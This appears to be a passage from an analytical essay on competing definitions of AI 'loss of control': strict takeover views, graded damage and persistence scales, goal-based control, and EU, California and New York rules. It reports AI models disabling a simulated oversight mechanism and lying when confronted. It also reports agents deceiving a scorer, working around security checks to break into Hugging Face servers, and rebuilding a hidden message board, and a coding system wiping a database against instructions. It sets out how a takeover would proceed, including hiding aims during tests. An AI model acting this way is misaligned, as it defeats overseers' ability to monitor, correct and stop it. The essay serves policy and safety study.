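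The word "anyone" rules out some cases that might seem to qualify. If thieves steal a model and run it for their own purposes, they control it even though its owner no longer does. Defining control as an ability rules out other cases, because a company that can stop its system has control even if it hasn't noticed that it should stop it. By that standard, OpenAI probably kept control of its agents in July 2026, even while it did not know what they were doing.

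*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of scientists that April, has almost the same definition. It refers to "human control" instead of anyone's control, and its example of such a system is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a different definition in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. Their statement, as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks". The quoted definition depends on how bad the outcome is and does not mention whether people can reverse it, which is the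 test in the other definitions.

An outcome can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. An AI program that spread this way but did little damage would be a loss of control under their definition but not under the Shanghai one. A system that caused a catastrophe before someone switched it off might count only under the Shanghai definition. People who hold the strict view are mostly thinking of cases that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

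The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), changed the wording so that regaining control had to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose a system had spread through a country's data centres, and engineers knew they could stop it by cutting off the national power supply for a month. They would have a clear path to regaining control, so the older wording arguably would not cover the case, but the newer wording would. Stix and colleagues had already pointed out that the older wording left such cases open. The newer wording is easier to use for planning because it includes emergencies that people can still do something about. But the report gives no figure for what counts as "extremely costly".

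Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) kept the phrase "no clear path" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, their July update of the Singapore document, and added that the definition covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. This addition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the view, which developed around a scenario in which the system resists human control.

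### How a takeover would happen

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that scenario in a 2014 book. Russell, a computer scientist, has made a similar case for a general audience, and in 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into premises that readers could dispute one at a time. The argument has roughly five steps.

First, an AI system acquires a goal that nobody intended. A faulty proxy is one possible cause. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, some with invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it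 and went to the old location.

Second, almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. In Russell's example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." This holds even if the machine has no fear of death and no interest in power for its own sake.

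Some researchers have tried to show this mathematically. To illustrate, suppose a system can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it, which leaves nine others to choose from. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best for the system's goal, avoiding shutdown is the better choice nine times out of ten. If money and computing power increase the other outcomes to 99, it is the better choice 99 times out of 100. So resources are useful for much the same reason as survival, because both give the system more outcomes to choose from.

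The result depends on treating all goals as equally likely, but training does not pick goals at random, and developers are trying to produce the unusual system that accepts being switched off. Bengio and colleagues say that some of the key models rely, for simplicity, on a false assumption of this kind, and that researchers cannot yet directly observe a "goal" in a general-purpose model. The mathematics is therefore a reason to worry about a system that has acquired the wrong goal, but it is little help in estimating how often training will produce one.

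Third, the system hides what it is doing. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is home. A more capable system might work out that its developers would retrain it if they discovered its goal. It would then have a reason to behave well in tests whether its goal was good or bad, so good test results would be weak evidence of a good goal.

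By early 2026 researchers had seen simple forms of this in the laboratory. In tests described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers when confronted. Later, without any such instruction, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to deceive an automated scorer, though apparently not people.

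Fourth, the system gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody can stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. If people could cut off any one of these, the system could not keep operating on that scale, though it might survive in some places. It might prevent people from doing so by hacking, persuasion, copying itself or developing better AI. Experts don't agree on what combination of abilities would be enough.

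Finally, the situation becomes permanent, because software that can copy itself and maintain its own machines need not die as a human dictator eventually does. Some researchers think the result could be human extinction, and others describe people surviving but no longer having much influence over what happens. Gruetzemacher expects the cases where regaining control is impossible to vary in severity but last indefinitely.

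All five steps have to go wrong for people, which is one reason expert estimates of the likelihood of this outcome range from implausible to likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Their early 2026 assessment that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous work seems outdated after the July break-in, although the agents involved in it never came close to a decisive advantage.

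### Takeovers and side effects compared

The takeover scenario differs from the side effects of optimising a proxy in six main ways.

| | Takeover | Side effect of optimising a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| What the system aims at | An unintended goal that power over people would help it reach | The score its makers chose; effects on people are a means or a by-product |
| Response to correction | Evades or resists it | Usually none, so a new proxy or an off switch works |
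| Speed | Possibly sudden, after a long period of good behaviour | Often gradual, though the July break-in took days |
| Visibility | The system hides its aim | Often nobody hides the effect, but the proxy does not measure it |
| Who gains power | The AI system | Usually the operator, if anyone |
| Whether people can undo the harm | No, or only at extreme cost | Often, though some effects outlast the system |

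On the strict view, the most important difference between a feed that maximises clicks and a takeover is resistance to correction. An engineer who wants to change the feed's goal may have to argue with managers who like the revenue, but the feed does nothing to prevent the change. If the managers refuse, people still control the feed, even if they are the wrong people or are making a bad decision. In a takeover, the system would also work against the engineer.

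The last row is less clear-cut. Bob, whom a feed turned into a conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, may still believe the theories after the company fixes the feed. If a hospital's ranking delays someone's treatment and they die, changing the ranking won't bring them back. Defenders of the strict view can accept that these harms are permanent and still deny that anyone has lost control, because their definition requires control of the system to be irrecoverable, and the hospital can change its ranking the next day.

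The first row doesn't completely separate the two cases either, since a faulty proxy is one way a system could acquire a dangerous goal. Whether pursuing a proxy leads to seeking power is a separate, empirical question. The Hugging Face agents had features from both columns, since they were trying to pass a test but worked around security checks to do so.

### When people hand control over

In the takeover scenario, a system works against the people trying to control it. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control, and distinguish it from a passive kind in which the system does not resist. In the passive kind, people may hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee usefully. They may also stop checking decisions they could check, because they trust the system and nobody requires checks. Competition can speed this up, since a company or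 government that insists on checking everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

The loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on active loss of control and mentions the passive kind only in a footnote. Some of the relevant evidence is in a separate chapter on human autonomy. In one clinical study, clinicians who had used AI to help with diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people labelling data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra effort. Neither group had lost control in the strict sense, but if people lose the skill to do a job or the habit of checking the AI's work, taking the job back becomes harder.

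Suppose a country lets an AI system decide which power stations run each hour, to keep electricity cheap. In the first year, the engineers who used to do this could take over again within a day. By the tenth year they have retired, the grid has become too complicated to run by hand, and switching the system off would mean months of blackouts. The system has never deceived anyone or resisted an instruction. Yet regaining control has gone from easy to extremely difficult, and there was no particular day on which the country lost it.

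It is unclear how the strict view should classify the tenth year. The government can still order the system switched off, so it arguably has control and is choosing not to use it. But that ability means little if using it would cause a disaster. Even sources that share a definition disagree about this. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 report's wording but counts long overdependence on AI as an "accidental" loss of control, alongside groups of AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. The report sets the passive kind aside, while the 2026 Singapore document includes it.

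A defender could say that passive cases count once recovery becomes extremely difficult. This is consistent, and I'd guess most people who include them mean this.

But it gives up much of what made the view attractive. Going back gets harder by degrees, so someone has to decide how hard it must be before people have lost control, much as those who treat loss of control as a matter of degree must set a threshold. It also becomes harder to distinguish loss of control from side effects, because the system running the grid has no goal except the proxy its operators gave it. Together, many such systems could leave people with little say over their own institutions even if none of them seeks power. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

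### Reasons for a strict definition, and the danger of applying it too late

One practical reason for a strict definition is that the worst cases call for drastic measures, which would not be justified if a feed had merely made its users angrier. Gruetzemacher considers shutting down electricity and industrial production in such cases, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He also argues that a hostile system would adapt to attempts to stop it, so people would need a planned series of increasingly severe measures. An accidental failure stops when someone breaks the connections that sustain it, so an automatic cut-out, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, may be enough.

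Another concern, raised by Stix and colleagues, is that without a clear definition people may "cry wolf" over minor failures and make the public sceptical of the serious danger. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, a model that cheats on a test could count. So could a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, even though regaining control of it was simple. Neither case would count under the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s wording. Stix and colleagues, however, propose grading cases by seriousness rather than keeping the term only for the worst.

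A narrow definition might also help governments agree when they mean different things by "control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control and generally treats it as anything short of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, analysts discussing Xi Jinping's reference to loss of control in a 2026 speech note that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Governments that disagree about all of these might still agree that they don't want a system nobody can stop. The Chinese and Western scientists who signed the Shanghai statement agreed on roughly that.

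One objection to the strict definition is that people could apply it only when it was too late, because they have not lost control until they have no clear way to regain it. They may not even know whether they have reached that point, since an operator struggling to stop a system might find a way tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that, if AI advances extremely fast and systems hide their aims, waiting until the risk is clear may not leave enough time to prepare.

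Defenders can reply that people can watch for a disaster before it meets the definition. Biologists call a species extinct only when its last member has died, but they don't wait until then to protect it. Researchers can likewise look for the abilities and habits that a takeover would require. Casper and colleagues list several that researchers can already test for, including whether a system can copy itself without help and whether it resists shutdown. They treat the results as early evidence about particular abilities, not as proof that current systems could escape control altogether. The Shanghai signatories took a similar position when they warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' safety efforts.

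The reply is a good one, but it depends on a warning that works. Casper and colleagues report that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model produced so many remarks about possibly being in a test that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. People can also misjudge a warning that does arrive, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. What they saw was not loss of control in the strict sense, but someone still needed to stop the agents.

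Early warnings are harder to find for passive loss of control. Researchers can test whether a model copies itself to another server when given the chance. But testing whether a country could still run its grid without AI would require switching the AI off for a while, and the more the country depended on it, the less willing people would be to try.

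## The view that loss of control comes in degrees

The country that becomes dependent on an AI-run power grid over ten years is a difficult case for the strict view, because anyone who holds it has to say in which year the country lost control. People who think loss of control comes in degrees can say that the country lost a little in the second year and a great deal by the tenth. They can also say that an operator loses some control if it cannot stop its system for an hour, and more if it cannot stop it for a month.

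Engineers in other fields already use "loss of control" for brief failures. Stix and colleagues looked at how safety-critical industries use the term and found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a vehicle has begun to turn away from the path its driver intended. Pilots and drivers often recover from these failures, and neither usage implies that the machine intended anything. Cybersecurity agencies use the term for unauthorised access to personal data, and nuclear regulators use it both for a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and for a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues concluded that these definitions are of limited use for AI, partly because an AI system might itself drive the loss of control. That is fair, but the aviation usage shows that a term can cover recoverable failures and still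 be useful.

The main proposals for grading loss of control measure different things, so a side effect that ranks high on one scale may not appear on another.

### Apollo Research's three classes

In November 2025, Stix and three co-authors at Apollo Research tried to infer what researchers mean by loss of control from the disasters those researchers describe. They began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, most of which never use the term. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome, and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They then dropped any too vague for them to estimate the economic damage, which left 12.

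They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the system's further actions and any process it has already set off. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones up again. A death therefore adds to an event's severity, but its irreversibility doesn't add to the event's persistence.

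| Class | Harm | Stopping it | Estimated damage | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Easy and cheap | Under about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | As bad as possible, notably human extinction | Impossible | About $550 trillion | 4 |

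In one of their examples of a Deviation, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The eight Bounded scenarios range from an AI system that steals about $3 billion to a pandemic that causes $120 trillion in damage.

The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies listed threats serious enough to count as national events. An earthquake or flood qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data qualified at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues used the higher figure, adjusted for inflation. They found no agreed figure for an existential catastrophe, so they placed the upper line near a rough estimate of the cost of human extinction, as an illustration.

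They warn that none of the boundaries is exact and that the classes are meant to give people intuitions. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, likewise calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

The measurements behind the graph are a bigger problem than the exact position of the lines. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for severity. They used the same dollar figure for persistence, because the scenarios rarely had enough detail to estimate it separately. Both axes therefore plot the same number, so all 12 scenarios lie along a diagonal. The graph cannot show an event that does enormous damage but is easy to stop, or one that does little damage but is impossible to stop.

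Putting a price on harm also has odd results. Stix and colleagues valued each life at $50,000 for the worst pandemic on their list. At that price, an accident that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1 billion and count as a Deviation. They surely don't intend this, and valuing each life at $10 million would lower the threshold for leaving that class to 140 deaths. But the class of a deadly event would then depend heavily on the value chosen for a life, which has nothing to do with control.

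Because no concrete scenario fell below $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues infer that loss of control does not cover smaller events, and for the rest of their report they use the term only for Bounded and Strict cases. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen works about the dangers of future AI, whose writers had little reason to describe an unwanted purchase. Their inference also gives this graded account a high threshold, which excludes most of what people might call a small loss of control.

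### Where a slow side effect would fall

In one of the eight Bounded scenarios, optimising a proxy has a side effect, much as it did with the feeds described earlier. The scenario comes from a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, who imagined an email assistant whose makers track how much people use it. Over several years, many users grow anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence. By the time everyone notices, many people have become excessively distrustful, and the makers wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email.

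To estimate the cost of this, Stix and colleagues assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rose by one percentage point. That would be 2.74 million more people, each with $2,305 a year in extra medical costs, for a total of about $6.3 billion a year. So a slow, widespread side effect can count as Bounded loss of control even if nobody meant to cause harm and no AI system resisted human control.

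However, this result depends on the size of the rise and how long costs are counted. If the rise were 0.2 percentage points, the cost would be about $1.3 billion a year and the scenario would be a Deviation. If it were 0.1 points, the total cost would stay below the threshold for two years and pass it in the third. Stix and colleagues costed this scenario for one year and gave no general rule for how long to count. The choice of period may determine how a slow side effect is classified, though it hardly matters for an explosion or a theft.

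The email assistant also shows why persistence needs its own measure. The harm was easy to stop in that the makers could presumably have changed the product within days of understanding the problem, but hard to stop in that distrustful people might go on making each other distrustful after the change. It lasted for years mainly because nobody noticed it, and neither part of the definition of persistence covers the time it takes to notice a harm.

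At least two more of the Bounded scenarios start with a proxy. In one, power companies hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising the wrong target, and the systems cause longer and longer blackouts to keep supply and demand in balance. Stix and colleagues put the damage at about $2.3 trillion. In the other, a security system pursues "perfect security" by locking administrators out, until hospitals and ports can barely operate. Their estimate of $13.3 trillion is the midpoint of a range from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, which they got by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States. Unlike the email assistant, both systems eventually block human attempts to intervene.

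A side effect that costs little money is harder to place on the graph. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. Yet two of their four extinction scenarios come from works mainly about people permanently losing power over their future. They recorded these as extinction because one author thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment and the other calls it a "salient route". The graph has no place for a future in which people are healthy and prosperous but no longer have much say over their institutions. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work might measure effects on health or well-being instead of money. That would help with the email assistant, but people can lose influence without feeling any worse.

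### Warning levels, and a definition with no minimum

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, grades the evidence that loss of control is approaching. It uses a method from intelligence agencies, which list behaviour that would signal a threat and then watch for documented cases of it. The report's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an unintended goal) and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

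At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated cases in systems that people are using, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm, and a single case may combine three or more indicators. At Level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and the harm is large.

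Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors decline to say which level applies today. But they report that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, research and systems in use, which by their criteria seems to rule out Levels 0 and 1.

These levels mostly reflect how common and well established a behaviour is, so a mild failure seen everywhere could rank above a dangerous one seen once. They are also based on the assumption that a test has no effects outside the test. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a controlled test, as at Level 1, but it harmed another company and combined several indicators, as at Level 4.

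Side effects could fit into this scheme mainly as goal misgeneralisation. One of the report's examples is AI coding assistants. Researchers who analysed more than 7,700 AI-generated files found security weaknesses in about 12% of the code. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain this by saying that the models optimise for completing code and fail at the real objective, secure and reliable software. That sounds more like a proxy that leaves something out than like goal misgeneralisation, which they define as a goal that works in training and then fails or causes harm in new situations. A coding assistant graded only on completing code could write insecure code in exactly the situations it trained on. The scheme covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes feeds and hospital rankings.

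Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a definition with a much lower bar. It considers an AI system out of control if the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Neither condition requires harm. The first covers any system that raises its proxy while missing the intended goal, even if an engineer could switch it off immediately. A system that does just what people want also counts as out of control if nobody could check or stop it.

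The same glossary quotes a Chinese white paper on AI agents that describes "behavioral loss of control", in which an agent leaves its planned course because of "objective-function misalignment", among other causes. An objective function is the formula whose value a system tries to raise, so misalignment here roughly means that a proxy doesn't match the goal it stands for. But the white paper's definition also requires unpredictable physical consequences. It could cover an agent that sends a warehouse robot into a wall, though it probably wouldn't cover a feed that changes people's politics.

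Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the glossary entry, suggests borrowing two further tests from international law. A state has overall control of an armed group if it pays for or equips the group and also organises or plans its military actions. It has effective control of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. Li proposes substituting an AI system for the armed group. A company that runs a feed and sets its target would then have overall control of the feed, but would lack effective control of a manipulative strategy that the feed discovered by itself. These tests distinguish two degrees of control without any estimate of damage, but they provide no way to tell which degree matters in a given case.

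### What the laws count

Lawmakers have a practical reason to set thresholds, since a company needs to know what it must report. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to meet their duties under the AI Act. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 under which the Department of Energy would assess the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios and other incidents.

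| Text | What loss of control means | Least harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A risk of significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale |
| SB 53 | Not defined | One death or bodily injury |
| RAISE Act | Not defined | One death or bodily injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven kinds of behaviour | None for the first six |

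The EU, California and New York rules cover only large general-purpose models. The two states' rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. None of the three covers an ordinary news feed or hospital ranking, whatever harm it does. They could cover a chatbot or software agent built on a frontier model (one of the largest and most advanced).

The EU definition looks broad enough to cover many side effects. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be honest, but training on users' ratings keeps making it flatter them. The company can still modify the chatbot or shut it down, but it arguably cannot direct it reliably, and losing any one of these abilities counts as loss of control. The code narrows the definition's scope by treating loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU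 market and be able to spread at scale. Stix and colleagues argue on these grounds that the code was never meant to cover Deviations, and they are probably right. The code also lists harmful manipulation as a separate risk, so a company might classify the chatbot's flattery as that instead. But that category covers "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, which may not describe a side effect that nobody planned.

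The EU code requires companies to report incidents based on the harm involved, and the threshold is much lower than for a systemic risk. Companies have two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. Health includes mental health, and a model's indirect involvement counts. If a chatbot optimising for high ratings drove one user into a severe mental illness, the company could therefore have to report it, whether or not anyone thinks the company had lost control of the chatbot.

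California's law works the other way round. It makes companies report loss of control but doesn't define it. Developers must tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
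- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law's best-known figures, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, are part of the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the loss-of-control clause, one injury is enough. A summary by the law firm ZwillGen merges the clauses and describes a critical safety incident as behaviour that causes or "materially risks death, serious injury, or loss of control over the system". On that reading, a company would have to report a mere risk of losing control, but the statute requires an actual death or injury.

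A slow side effect is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk under California law, because the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The email assistant did none of these, and its users' anxiety is probably not a "bodily injury".

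A sudden side effect could fall under the loss-of-control clause, depending on what "loss of control" means. Suppose a clinic uses an agent built on a frontier model to manage its appointments and tells it to reduce the average wait. The agent cancels the patients who would take longest to see, and one of them dies. The death meets the threshold for harm. On the strict view, the clause doesn't apply, because the clinic could have switched the agent off that morning and so never lost control. On the graded view, it may well apply. The term may stay unclear, because the yearly updates that the law requires a state agency to recommend cover only the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies that develop them.

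According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York uses the same wording because Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline. In New York, a company has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large developers that fail to report one face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The term's vagueness matters more because a company has only three days to interpret it and could be fined for getting it wrong.

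The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the widest definition. In the wording that Stix and colleagues quote, a system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it acts contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from rules, changes safety constraints without permission, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals other than the intended ones, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The most natural reading requires harm only for the last item. A court might decide that "otherwise" implies harm in the others too, but on the plain wording, an agent that formats a document in the wrong style meets the definition, because it has acted contrary to its instructions.

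The definition is broad, but it may not cover a proxy failure. A feed that maximises clicks does what it was programmed to do, so it doesn't meet the first condition. It might meet the fifth, because its designers wanted informed readers and it maximises clicks instead. But if the company really wanted clicks, the feed wouldn't meet that condition however much it harmed readers. The company would then have to rely on the last condition and argue about what counts as unpredictable.

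### Learning from small failures, and the problem of ordinary faults

The main practical argument for counting small failures as loss of control is that people can learn from them before a large one. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* defends incident reporting because governments need to hear about incidents early enough to intervene before they become catastrophes. Stix and colleagues similarly think some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". If OpenAI's on-call staff had had a category for small losses of control in June, they might have recorded the agents' message board as one and passed it to someone who understood it.

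Grading loss of control also helps people respond in proportion to its severity. Apollo Research argues that each degree needs its own legal duties, and that treating them all alike makes people overreact to minor failures and prepare poorly for serious ones. A company might log a Deviation internally, report a Bounded case to a regulator, and rehearse its response to a Strict one with the government.

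The existing laws provide little of this. In California and New York, that clause does not require companies to report a loss of control that hurts nobody. The deception clause does not require harm, but it has several other conditions. The EU code defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, though it mentions them mainly as background for reports on serious incidents that did happen. The two states also keep individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These rules should help officials respond to injuries, but they are less likely to help other companies prevent similar ones.

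One objection is that a low threshold would count ordinary software faults as losses of control. A spam filter that hides a job offer and a program that misreads an invoice have both failed to serve their intended goals, which is enough to qualify under the first half of the Tsinghua definition. If every such error counted, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read, and the term would no longer distinguish the failures worth worrying about.

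Stix and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum level of damage, which excludes the spam filter. But the amount of damage is a poor guide to whether people have lost control. A faulty software update could crash hospital computers around the world and do more than $1.4 billion of damage, even if engineers withdrew it within the hour. Few people would call that a loss of control over AI. Yet a program that copied itself from server to server and resisted every attempt to remove it would count as a Deviation as long as it did little damage.

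A better reply is to grade loss of control by how persistent a failure is, measured separately from the damage it does. An ordinary fault is gone once engineers find and fix it, but a system that optimises a proxy may find another way to the same result after someone blocks the first. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been using as a message board, the next batch of agents had a new board running within days. One could grade a failure by how long people take to notice it, how many attempts they need to stop it and how much those attempts cost. The spam filter would score close to zero. A feed would score low if one change of proxy solved the problem, and higher if the harm came back under each new proxy.

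Stix and colleagues' definition of persistence already goes some way towards this. They lacked data, because the scenarios they read seldom describe how anyone stopped the harm. Real incidents could provide that data if companies recorded the failed attempts to stop the harm as well as the one that worked.

Even then, the scale would measure only what an operator or a government can do. The people who grew anxious about their email could have stopped using the assistant, but they could not have changed it or stopped everyone else from using it.

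## The view that people lose control when they can no longer reach their own goals

Someone who works in an office full of email assistants may want to get on with her distrustful colleagues, but find that nothing she does seems to help. She may not care whether the assistants' makers could have switched them off. On the third view, she has lost some control because she can no longer reach a goal she once could, whether or not the makers can still change the assistants.

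Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) develop this view in the most detail in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that people write at length about losing control to AI without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. Winning the lottery doesn't qualify, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Tomorrow's sunrise doesn't qualify either, because it will happen whatever anyone does. One of their examples is a farmer who controls his fields and has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he can't cook.

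So controlling an AI system is different from being in control, because people could firmly control a system and still not get what they wanted from it. Chin and colleagues also say that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. This is less plausible for a very capable system, since people would then depend on it never interfering with their goals.

### What people need in order to be in control

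Chin and colleagues set out four requirements, and a bad proxy can break any of them.

On this view, people must be able to set and change their goals to stay in control. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or cancel the trip, but one who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday. A proxy can undermine this ability by replacing the goal. Researchers who set out to publish good work, for example, may end up trying to publish as many papers as possible. An organisation that lets AI draft its strategy runs a similar risk, because such systems typically optimise for revenue, costs and market share, which are easy to count. If it has paid a lot for a system built around one number, it may also be reluctant to pay for a different system.

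People also need a working feedback loop, in which they notice what is happening, decide what to do, act, and check the result. A bus company does this when it reviews its routes. If it measures demand by counting users of its timetable app, it will miss many elderly passengers and may cut the routes they depend on, even if its managers decide sensibly and act promptly on the data they have.

The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard because it is too weak, because it checks the temperature too rarely, or because its owner has capped its power to save fuel. Klarna, a financial technology company, had an AI assistant that resolved routine customer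 queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for its staff. The company slowed its hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and it had to recruit again. The fast times were for routine queries, so they were little guide to how the assistant would handle difficult ones.

Finally, anyone who acts for other people has to pursue goals that fit theirs. If a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for every parcel they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcels and keep them. Wells Fargo, an American bank, was accused of pushing its staff so hard to sell customers extra accounts that the staff opened fake ones.

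The last two requirements conflict. The delivery company could fix every driver's route and allow no exceptions, but while this would make stealing harder, it would also make it harder to get round a closed road. A stricter proxy can therefore make a company less able to cope with surprises.

### Whose control, and at what level

In a takeover, control passes from people to machines, but Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without machines gaining it. They mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Both sellers wanted to sell the book and neither could, but the programs had not taken charge of the book trade. Institutions can lose control in the same way. Fake evidence is now easy to produce and hard to check, so a court can fall behind in checking it even if the court uses no AI itself.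 The judges then lose some of their ability to find out what happened, and no AI system gains it.

Several parties can also lose control at once, or one can lose it while another keeps it. A delivery driver who steals the parcels he carries is in control of his own goals, while his employer has lost control of its deliveries. When the Titanic sank, most of the people on board died, but some survivors lost only their luggage and reached America later than planned. Chin and colleagues conclude that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level.

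By this definition, Hugging Face lost control of its own servers for a few days in July 2026, even though OpenAI could have stopped the agents throughout. OpenAI's loss was different, because its test no longer measured what its models could do by honest means. If the question is only whether "control was lost", people will disagree because they will answer for different parties and goals.

### Christiano's slow failure and Critch's production web

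Years before this definition, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how a whole society might lose control in much the same sense. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that a catastrophe would probably not begin with a malicious machine surprising its makers. The first half of his essay is about measurement. Someone who wants to persuade a man to vote for a candidate can use trial and error, testing many messages and keeping whatever works. Trial and error can't find the best way to help him decide whether he ought to vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good.

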